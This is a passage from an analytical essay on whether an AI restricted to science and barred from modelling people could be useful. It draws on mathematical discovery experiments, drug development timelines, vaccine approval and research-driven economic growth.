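Most of the work in the solar example went into replacing "cheaper" with something measurable. The specification problem arises here because a system can satisfy every written requirement and still produce something nobody wants. Researchers who favour avoiding human models accept that this is a serious difficulty for their approach. A system that learns from people's preferences gets information about useful behaviour directly from them. Without that source, people have to turn useful tasks into well-specified tasks that make no reference to humans, either by themselves or with help from other systems that don't model humans.

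Even pure mathematics has this problem. A public website catalogues more than a thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on the 700 that the site still listed as open. The agent's own checker kept 212 answers, and mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them. They found 137 fundamentally wrong and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős meant. The other 50 were valid answers to misread or badly stated questions, many of them trivial.

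Aletheia missed the intended meaning of some problems even though it runs on a general language model trained on human writing. A common cause was that nobody had given the agent the website's definitions, so it picked a different legitimate meaning for a technical term. In one case the website had copied the problem accurately, but Erdős himself had stated it wrongly.

Writing a problem in a formal language removes ambiguity, but the formal version can state a different problem from the one intended. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not match the intended problem. Some errors came from the translation into Lean, some from unstated mathematical conventions, and some from mistakes in the original text.

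The same project shows how a restricted system can help. DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove the statements, and when people inspect its successes, they mostly find errors in the wording. A prover can find an absurdly easy solution without knowing anything about people. Someone who knows what the question was for can tell from such a solution that the statement is wrong, but still has to correct it.

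### How much does the system need to be told?

One critic of avoiding human models argued that the most useful systems will be those that receive and correctly interpret the most bits of information about what people want. Each bit, equivalent to the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question, halves the number of ways the system might behave. Ten bits leave about one possible behaviour in a thousand, and 30 leave about one in a billion. But a system with enough bits to know what people want also understands people very well, so it has a human model. Withholding the bits would limit how useful the system could be.

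Suppose the request for the solar cell sets four requirements, covering efficiency, cost, lifetime and lead content. Picking one measurable quantity from a list of a thousand takes about 10 bits, and setting its value to the nearest hundredth of its range takes about 7. The four requirements therefore take about 68 bits and narrow the possibilities to roughly one in 300 billion billion. Yet 68 bits is less than the computer storage for nine typed characters, and it gives the system almost no information about people.

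Four requirements would not be enough, because a panel could meet all of them and still shatter in hail. But a hundred requirements of this kind would take only 1,700 bits, and engineers already write such lists as industry standards. The critic's reasoning fails here because a system can hold many bits about solar panels without being able to predict a single human choice. The reasoning is much stronger for a personal assistant or a new city district, where nobody can list the requirements in advance and most of them depend on how particular people will react. A requirement such as "no undesirable side effects" also contains far more information than its length suggests, most of it in what counts as "undesirable".

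Which bits of information are missing matters more than how many. In the Erdős experiment, about one technically correct answer in five addressed the intended problem. The rest were worthless for lack of information that, by the halving rule, amounted to little more than two bits per problem. Engineering tasks often need few bits about people, but whoever writes the specification has to notice which ones they have left out.

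### What makes a scientific question important?

Philosophers of science disagreed about how to choose problems long before anyone proposed letting a machine do it. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that scientists should choose their own problems because no central planner could know enough to direct them. He compared scientists to people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle, each watching the pieces that others fit and looking for the next step that has become possible.

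A machine could do much of the work of choosing problems. If it could read other people's results, it could notice when a new method makes an old question answerable. But Polanyi held that a finding's scientific value depends on the intrinsic interest of its subject, as well as on its accuracy and its importance to existing theory. He thought biology was less exact than physics but made up for it because living things interest us more. A science-only AI could estimate accuracy and theoretical importance, but it would have no grounds for treating living things as more interesting than inanimate ones.

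Philip Kitcher went further in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), arguing that nature does not supply a list of important questions. He compared scientific theories to maps. An underground railway map and a geological map of the same city can both be accurate, and what each should include depends on what its users want to do. On his account, a question is significant because answering it would satisfy someone's curiosity or serve a practical aim, and questions that would help to answer it gain some of that significance. In the solar example, the colour of a crystal matters only because people want cheap electricity.

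Kitcher calls science well-ordered when it follows the research agenda that people representing society's different viewpoints would agree on after learning the relevant facts and listening to each other. A science-only AI could tell those people what is feasible and what it would cost, but it could not replace any of them. Kitcher's account therefore fits well with the restricted design, in which people choose the goals and the AI derives the sub-problems.

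As Polanyi's account shows, this division of labour could miss discoveries whose use nobody foresees. The biologists who first noticed odd repeats in bacterial DNA weren't looking for a gene-editing tool, and no list of practical goals would have led to CRISPR. To make such discoveries, a system needs some sense of what is worth exploring before anyone knows its use.

### Can a program recognise an interesting idea?

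Mathematics offers the best chance of defining what makes a result interesting without referring to people. One proposal is that a result is interesting if it makes the rest of mathematics shorter. A lemma that takes 50 lines to prove and saves 5 lines in each of 100 other proofs shortens the total by 450 lines. A program can measure this by itself and could, in principle, keep the results that save the most lines.

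Early programs used cruder rules. Douglas Lenat's AM (1976) started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and roughly 250 hand-written rules for inventing and rating new ones. One rule favoured extreme cases, so after AM had defined the divisors of a number, it looked at numbers with very few divisors, which led it to the primes. It later rediscovered Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Then it stopped producing worthwhile concepts, because rules written for sets gave little guidance about numbers. Lenat and John Seely Brown later concluded that some of the credit belonged to AM's programming language, in which small changes to a short program often happen to produce meaningful mathematics.

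Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, had a narrower subject and a better filter. It proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. It kept a conjecture only if the conjecture held for every graph in its collection and, for at least one of them, gave a tighter limit than every conjecture already on the list. That rule contains nothing about people, yet mathematicians published papers on the conjectures it selected. The Ramanujan Machine, which a team at the Technion in Israel presented in 2021, computes endlessly nested fractions to many decimal places and looks for matches with constants such as π and *e*. Some of its formulas were new and others were already known. Most of what made the formulas interesting was that they involved famous constants, which people had chosen in advance.

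More recent work tries to learn the filter. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that invents definitions and conjectures by applying simple rules, such as fixing one variable or negating a condition. A language model writes many small scoring programs that rate how interesting each new idea is, and a search keeps and recombines the best of these programs. They led to more discoveries in elementary number theory than hand-written ones did. But the scoring programs were judged by whether they led to concepts on a list of well-known human mathematics, which the language model had presumably read about. The experiment shows that a program can learn to find concepts people already consider interesting, which is easier than finding good new ones.

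Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, recorded which theorems the contributors to Mathlib, Lean's main library, mark as main results, include in lists of important theorems or give a name. He predicted those choices from 15 features, such as the length of the statement and the number of earlier results the proof builds on. For main results, the method ranked a chosen theorem above an unchosen one from the same subfield in 78% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. For listed and named theorems, the figure was 83%. A general language model given only the statements did slightly worse, and one also given the proofs did about as well or better.

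Mathematicians tended to single out theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements and drew on several subfields. These preferences partly held in two other libraries with different contributors. How often later proofs used a theorem was a much weaker predictor of whether mathematicians singled it out, which counts against the simplest version of the compression idea. For definitions, though, later use was the best predictor.

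Gangloff's method is technically a human model, since it learns from people's choices. But it has only one weight for each of its 15 features, a few of which rely on language models, and it would be useless for manipulating anybody. Developers could probably give a science-only AI some mathematical taste without moving it far up the human-modelling scale, but that taste would remain rough. Choosing between close variants is a large part of what a working mathematician does. When the program had to pick the real theorem from a set of duller variants, without clues from the surrounding text, it succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random choice.

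### When is an answer good enough?

The solar example looks straightforward partly because people have already explored that route. In new research, someone has to decide which failures are final and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

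The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and it finished with well over half of its model budget unspent. A separate run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

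Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own methods. Still, their criticisms were about basic reasoning. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal existed.

Ignorance of people cannot explain this, because the agents ran on general models trained on vast amounts of human writing. They also seem to have known roughly what the standard was. Their own automated reviewers never recommended acceptance in any round, although those reviewers might have rejected good papers too. The agents responded by adding caveats, but they needed to rethink the experiments. Judging when to abandon an idea seems to be a separate skill from understanding people, so a science-only AI would not necessarily be worse at it. But it would need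 that skill before anyone could trust it to find its own sub-problems in unfamiliar territory.

### Leaving the choice to people

People could choose the problems and let the machine solve them. AI companies already work this way with general models. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using about three eight-hour workdays of agent work for every workday of human work. But OpenAI also said that "people still set our research priorities", and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the company may keep such decisions for reasons of control as well as ability. Whatever the reason, a science-only AI would lose little by leaving priorities to people if developers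 of general AI do the same.

People have to spend time guiding these systems and checking their results. Over half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Aletheia finished its run on the Erdős problems in about a week, but Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest step came afterwards, when experts had to establish whether each solution was already known and whether it addressed the intended question. Experts have more to check as machines produce more. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI produced 722 mathematics manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Even at ten hours per manuscript, one expert working full time would need nearly four years to read them all.

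A restricted system could reduce the work of specifying a problem by asking questions. If each answer took a minute and provided one bit, a person could supply the 68 bits for the solar cell in just over an hour. But asking good questions requires knowing which differences people care about. An engineer would ask about lead straight away, while a system that knew nothing about people might start with the colour of the wiring. Its users would have to volunteer what matters or answer many more questions than a general AI would ask.

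How much it matters that a system does not understand people depends on how long it can work without consulting them. Once people have settled the requirements for a crystal in a solar cell, the system could search and simulate for months before it needed to ask them anything else, but if it were redesigning a hospital, it would need to consult them every day.

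## How far does a technical breakthrough go towards changing outcomes in the world?

A correct solution to a well-chosen problem changes nothing until people use it. The gap between a working result and its effects is easiest to measure in medicine, because every new drug has to pass through the same stages, which regulators record.

### From target to patient

A drug project begins with a target, usually a protein that researchers believe drives a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent, safe enough and able to reach the right part of the body. Researchers test the drug in cells and animals, then in three phases of human trials, and then a regulator decides whether to approve it.

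AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) quotes figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the length, size and success rate of the three phases. The other figures below, including all the costs, come from a 2010 model by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. Costs have risen since, but the proportions are still useful.

| Stage | What happens | Typical time | Cost per candidate | Share that move on |
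|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Researchers choose a target, then find and improve a molecule | 4.5 years | $14 million | 51% |
| Preclinical | Tests in cells and animals | 1 year | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | $15 million | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | $40 million | 33% |
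| Phase 3 | Comparison with a placebo or existing treatment, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | $150 million | 25% to 30% |
| Review | The regulator examines the evidence | 1.5 years | $40 million | 91% |

At these rates, 700 of every 1,000 drugs that enter human trials would pass phase 1, 231 would pass phase 2 and about 64 would pass phase 3. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, puts the overall success rate at 8% and the average development time at 12 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites a lower success rate, less than 5% across all three phases, and an average of 10.8 years and $671 million to complete them, including the cost of failures.

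Estimates of the full cost of a new drug vary even more. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million and a range from $318 million to $2.8 billion. Much of the variation comes from how analysts account for failed projects and for the cost of tying up money for years.

### What a faster start is worth

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as that part's share of the total time allows. Amdahl's law states this as a formula:

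overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the total time taken up by the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that work gets. In Paul's model, about 40% of the time passes before the first human trial, which would be about five of Narasimhan's 12 years, so *p* is 5/12. If an AI made those five years of work five times faster, the whole process would take eight years, a speed-up of 1.5. If it made them ten times faster, the process would take seven and a half years. If it made discovery and preclinical testing instant, seven years would remain, a speed-up of only 1.7.

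Suppose instead that the early work stays slow but candidates succeed in trials twice as often, 16% of the time instead of 8%. Each drug still takes 12 years, so Amdahl's law shows no gain, but more drugs win approval. If companies can afford to start human trials of 600 drugs a year, 48 will eventually be approved at the old rate and 96 at the new one. The figure of 48 is realistic, since the FDA approved about 50 new drugs a year from 2018 to 2024 and 46 in 2025, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*.

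Instant drug discovery would bring forward five years' worth of candidates, or 3,000 drugs. Even if companies found the money to test them all at once, this would produce a one-time gain of 240 approvals after seven years of trials and review. Doubling the success rate of drug candidates would add 48 approvals every year after the seventh, for a total of 240 by year 12 and 624 by year 20.

Instant discovery could do better than this if it also made candidates so cheap that companies tested many more of them. But at an 8% success rate, each extra approval requires testing 12 or 13 more drugs in people, and the trials are the expensive part. An AI that picks better candidates is therefore probably worth more than one that produces them faster.

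So far AI seems to have helped drug candidates pass early safety trials, which is less valuable than helping them prove effective. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that entered trials from 2015. Nearly 90% of those that finished phase 1 passed, compared with 40% to 65% historically. In phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works, about 40% passed, the same as other drugs. The phase 1 result may overstate AI's contribution, because most of the projects used familiar targets with fewer safety surprises.

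Raising the phase 1 rate in the table from 70% to 90% would increase the number of drugs that pass phase 3 from 64 to 82 per thousand. It would also send 200 more drugs into phase 2, where most of them would fail.

Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. AI is getting better at designing drugs that fit their targets, but most drugs that fail in trials already fit well. They fail because the target turns out to have little to do with the disease. The only conclusive way to test a target is to treat patients and wait, so no automatic score is available at the stage where success would be most valuable.

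Some researchers are trying to predict trial results. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a model called HINT that scored 0.85 out of 1 at predicting phase 3 outcomes but only 0.62 for phase 2. The scores are not strictly comparable, because they depend on how many drugs succeed in each phase. Another model predicted approvals fairly well, but it relied partly on earlier trial results and the company's track record, which help an investor choose between existing drugs but don't help a chemist design a better one.

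### A vaccine designed in two days

The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine took almost no time to design. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and by 13 January Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on the vaccine's sequence. They could move so quickly because years of research on related viruses had already shown which protein to copy and how to keep it in the right shape.

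The first volunteer received a dose of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine on 16 March 2020, and the FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. It took 342 days to get from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. Designing the vaccine took two of those days, so an instant design would have shortened the process by 0.6%.

Much of the remaining time was spent waiting for people to fall ill. About 30,000 volunteers in the phase 3 trial received either the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers counted the infections in each group. By the first analysis there had been 95 cases, 90 of them in the placebo group. Greater intelligence would not have made those infections happen sooner. Money and policy did save time, because the US government paid for factories to start production before the results were in.

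In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, argues that the mRNA vaccines should have won approval in about two months. To go that fast, regulators would probably have had to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers, or accept antibody levels as proof of protection. Those are decisions about acceptable risk, which a better vaccine designer could not have made.

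Once authorised, COVID-19 vaccines could protect people only if doses were available and people took them. By the end of 2021, about 62% of Americans had completed a first course, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any dose, mostly because supplies were short. In the United States the vaccines were free and plentiful, yet by May 2023 about 30% of the population had not completed a first course.

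### AI-designed drugs in late 2026

AlphaFold's database of protein structures is vast, but as of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. AlphaFold has contributed to some medicines in development. In 2023, for example, Insilico Medicine and its partners reported using one of its structures to find a molecule that attaches to a liver-cancer target. They needed only 30 days and seven synthesised compounds, but the molecule was only a starting point for a drug. It is also a little early to judge AlphaFold by drug approvals, because the database opened in 2021, and a 12-year project that began then would finish in 2033.

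Rentosertib, also from Insilico, is the most advanced drug for which AI both identified the target and generated the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, and is still in trials. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) explains that one program identified a protein called TNIK as the target and another generated the molecule that blocks it. According to the trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis. Rentosertib is an exception to the pattern of AI finding better molecules for known targets, and a science-only AI could do this kind of work.

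The phase 2a trial gave 71 patients in China one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, as Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reported. This is encouraging because existing drugs only slow the decline. But each group had only about 18 patients, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years.

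Insilico has said it took about 18 months to get from choosing the target to choosing a molecule. People first took the drug around the end of 2021, and the first phase 3 patient received a dose in September 2026. The company aims to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and treat them for 52 weeks. Xu expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). If approval comes in 2029 or 2030, testing in humans will have taken about eight years.

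The first AI drug to be approved is more likely to be zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics. The FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its designers combined machine learning with physics simulations that drugmakers had used for years.

Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, has not yet tested a drug in humans. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* says the company expected to begin by the end of 2026, five years after its launch. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and said its first programmes were still moving "towards clinical trials". There is no evidence yet on whether its models lead to drugs that help patients, though the models may well be as good as the company claims.

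### The same pattern in software

The adoption gap might be peculiar to medicine, where safety rules are strict and bodies respond slowly to treatment. Software is a useful comparison because it has far fewer such obstacles. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

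Developers who used all three generations of AI coding tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can use). Across four app marketplaces, new apps had become more common overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four.

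Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two count equally, the output of a stage is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *X* is what arrives from the previous stage, *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling *X* raises output by 21%. Making *X* infinite raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. Amdahl's law has the same form but with an elasticity of 0.5, so these human bottlenecks are tighter than the law alone would suggest.

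The study is observational, has little information on software quality and leaves out programs that companies write for their own use. New apps may also need more time to gain users. Still, the study suggests that the gap exists even where there are no clinical trials. The tools it covered ran on general language models, so a model's knowledge of people did not remove the bottlenecks.

### A century of biology in a decade?

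Amodei gives the best-known argument that AI could bring rapid gains anyway. He predicts that powerful AI could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that most progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. A few people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that a shortage of skill limits progress. Many of the discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists knew about the CRISPR system in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. Amodei therefore thinks that millions of copies of a brilliant virtual biologist could make such discoveries at least ten times faster.

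He doesn't claim that intelligence can do everything. He lists five things that limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- constraints from humans, including laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Because of these constraints, he expects a tenfold acceleration and doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year. But he thinks intelligence can gradually find ways around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He also points out that many projects can run at the same time. Running projects in parallel is a fair answer to Amdahl's law, which limits how soon any one drug can arrive, because many drugs can still arrive at once.

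In their project *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. The essay *Lab vs. Life* summarises their view that an advance passes through four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations, laws and norms change to make good use of them. Each step has its own speed limit, and experience at the later steps guides the earlier ones. Electricity is a standard example. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged the whole factory around many small motors.

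Neither side has changed its position much since. Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mainly about risks. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor directly challenged the idea of a century of progress in a decade. They argued that science already produces far more papers than before without matching gains in progress, so producing them even faster could make the real bottlenecks worse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they wrote that even a critic much more worried about AI's risks accepts their account of its slow effect on jobs.

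Amodei's most confident forecast is about inventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about effects on society, so both could be right. But they disagree about how soon patients would benefit. Amodei says most trials are slow only because they have to measure small benefits, so a drug that works really well could go from start to finish in about a year.

The statistics partly support him, because a treatment with a larger benefit can be tested on fewer patients. A common rule of thumb is that a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the benefit relative to the normal variation between patients. A small benefit of 0.2 requires 400 patients per group, and a large one of 0.8 requires only 25. But a large benefit doesn't make rare side effects easier to find. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, researchers can only be fairly confident that it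 affects fewer than one person in 1,000. A drug that prevents dementia also has to be tested for as long as dementia takes to appear, however large its benefit, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the disease.

Narasimhan's forecast lies between the two. He thinks AI could cut drug development from 12 years to about 8 within a decade, and he hopes the success rate will rise from 8% to 12%. He sits on Anthropic's board and Novartis works with Isomorphic, so he has no obvious reason to be pessimistic. At a 12% success rate, the same number of trials would produce about 50% more approvals. A tenfold increase in approvals would require a success rate of 80%, or many more trials.

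The evidence so far favours the slower forecasts for finished treatments, though it comes from systems much weaker than the one Amodei describes. His prediction is most plausible for diseases in which a good drug would have a large and quick effect. He is also more confident about AI inventing new technology than about it solving economic and political problems, which a science-only AI could not attempt.

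### Which delays could a science-only AI shorten?

Three things delay the effects of a technical breakthrough: the speed of natural processes, rules and organisations, and the need for people to agree. A science-only AI could reduce each delay, though mostly by changing the product or the evidence for it.

| Cause | Examples | What a science-only AI could offer | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
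| Physical | Cells grow and diseases progress at their own pace | Better laboratory models, early signs of benefit, more effective drugs | Tests in people, slow diseases, late side effects |
| Institutional | Separate trial phases, regulatory review, negotiations with hospitals | More efficient trial designs, clearer evidence | Permission to use the designs and accept the evidence |
| Persuasive | Patients refuse a trial or treatment, doctors keep to old habits | Products that ask less of people, such as one dose instead of three | Distrust of the product or its makers |

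Judging drugs by early signs of benefit could save the most time, but it brings back the specification problem. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because these predicted death. Researchers later ran a large trial and found that two of the drugs increased deaths. An AI that designed drugs to improve a marker could make the same mistake on a larger scale, so someone would still have to check that patients lived longer or felt better.

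Institutional delays can be large. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* compares ordinary phase 2 and 3 trials, which typically take 6.7 years one after the other, with a combined design that takes 37 months. The combined design comes from a trial in the nerve disease ALS that tests several drugs under one shared plan. It saves about 3.6 years, nearly as much as the four years saved by doing the five years of early work five times faster. People worked out this design without a powerful AI. A science-only AI could probably find better ones, since trial design is largely mathematics, but hospitals, companies and regulators would still have to agree to use them.

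Persuasion is harder for an AI limited to science and engineering, but good engineering can make it less necessary. Amodei gives the example of malaria, which is difficult to eradicate partly because people need treatment every time they catch it. A vaccine that worked after one dose would require only one visit, which would help people who live far from a clinic a lot but do very little for those who think vaccines are dangerous.

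### Can people do the rest?

Supporters of a science-only AI can reply that it doesn't need to talk to regulators or patients, because people already do that. This is correct as far as it goes. Drug companies employ trial managers, lawyers and sales staff, who could work on a molecule from an AI just as they work on one from a chemist. Rentosertib's trial, for example, doesn't require the software that designed the drug to understand the patients.

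A science-only AI would leave the human steps at human speed. A general AI could help with some of them, for example by drafting applications to regulators or finding suitable patients. Suppose such tasks take up two of the seven years that remain after instant discovery, and a general AI halves that time. It would then deliver a drug in six years, compared with seven for the science-only AI. The two years are a guess, but the difference would be modest under most assumptions, because so much of the time is spent waiting for patients' bodies to respond and for officials to decide. The adoption gap is therefore a strong reason to expect less from any AI, but a weaker reason to prefer a general one.

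The reply works less well at a larger scale. If a science-only AI produced ten times as many good candidates, people would have to run and review ten times as many trials, and there aren't enough staff or volunteers for that many. A general AI could do more of the office work, but it couldn't supply the volunteers. Companies with a science-only AI would do better to have it choose a few excellent candidates than produce thousands of promising ones.

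### Millions of choices or a few

The number of people who have to agree also depends on the technology. Each person who receives a vaccine has to consent to it, but only a few manufacturers have to agree to use a better catalyst for making fertiliser. They will want it if it saves them money, and farmers may never notice the change. Similarly, once the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had adopted a machine-learning model, everyone who used its forecasts could benefit without making any decision about AI.

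Amodei sees similar possibilities in public health. A government could fight malaria by releasing mosquitoes with a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population because nearly all of a carrier's offspring inherit it. This would take "one or a few centralized actions" rather than treating millions of people.

But when a few people decide for everyone, they can also block a technology for everyone. If 70% of individuals accept a vaccine, society still gets most of the benefit. If a project needs approval from ten governments and each independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%. Amodei observes that people usually adopt new health technologies when they can choose for themselves, and that the technologies society holds back, such as nuclear power, tend to depend on collective political decisions.

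Gene drives have followed that pattern. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London used one to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes within 11 generations. The research group Target Malaria spent years preparing to use gene drives in Burkina Faso, and as a first step released genetically modified mosquitoes without one. The country's government halted the project in August 2025, before anyone had released a gene-drive mosquito into the wild.

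A science-only AI would make a difference soonest in fields where a few organisations can use its results, already want them and do not need anyone else's permission. Industrial chemistry, forecasting and some kinds of computing meet these conditions. Most of medicine does not, although the benefits there may eventually be larger.

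## Could an AI barred from modelling people pay for itself?

Society gains far more from most inventions than their inventors earn, so a science-only AI could do a lot of good and still bankrupt its developer. Hubinger claims that AI for scientific problems could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI, but this claim is about the total gain, not the developer's share. The main opposing view is that most of AI's value comes from doing ordinary work with and for people.

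### How much growth comes from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend the opposing view in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They point out that US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from capital deepening, which means that each worker had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points of this to research by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett add 0.2 for public research. Research and development (R&D) therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how explain much of the rest.

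They then compare adding labour with adding research. An elasticity of output is the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%. For labour it is about 0.6, and for research they put it at roughly a fifth of that, or 0.12. Doubling the supply of labour would raise output by about 52%, while doubling research would raise it by about 9%. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be about 0.3, and doubling it would raise output by 23%. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is much more ordinary work to automate.

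Finally, Erdil and Barnett argue that companies would automate most other jobs before they automated a researcher's whole job. They went through 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. The others involve work such as preparing tissue samples. They conclude that an AI able to do everything a researcher does would already be able to do most other jobs.

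A science-only AI does even worse on this list. Five of the six reasoning tasks involve teaching, advising or writing for other people, which leaves only standardising drug doses and production methods. The list is crude, because such a system could also help plan studies and analyse samples. But the count matters because in Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), as in Amdahl's law, the gain from AI depends on both the share of research tasks it performs and how productive it is at them.

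The argument is convincing as a forecast of where general AI will earn its money, but much less so as a case against building a science-only AI. Even Erdil and Barnett accept that automating all R&D and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. That could double the growth rate of the US economy, which has grown by roughly 2.5% a year since 1988. The economists Trammell and Korinek are less sure. In the models they review, automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, but automating R&D alone might not.

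### What the growth statistics miss

Erdil and Barnett's one-fifth share is probably too low, because it leaves out the capital deepening that research causes. In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, firms can't keep growing just by buying more of the same machines. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, until new purchases only replace what wears out. Better technology makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital per worker. We can allow for this by dividing research's 0.4 points by labour's share of income, about 0.6, which gives 0.67 points, or 35% of productivity growth, still a minority.

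Automation is also hard to separate from research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find, from preliminary estimates for important parts of the US economy, that the economic gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Machines improve because engineers redesign them, and a science-only AI could help with that.

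*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply to Erdil and Barnett, argues that research rewards exceptional ability more than most jobs do. A surgeon has to avoid mistakes, while a scientist can succeed with one very good idea among many bad ones. The reply also points out that governments may care less about total growth than about leading in chips and weapons, where research matters most.

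A reader commented below it that a cure for cancer would be worth far more than its effect on the economy. Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel tried to measure that kind of value in *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), using estimates of how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death. They calculated that a permanent 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans, and a complete cure about $50 trillion. Hardly any of this would show up in productivity statistics.

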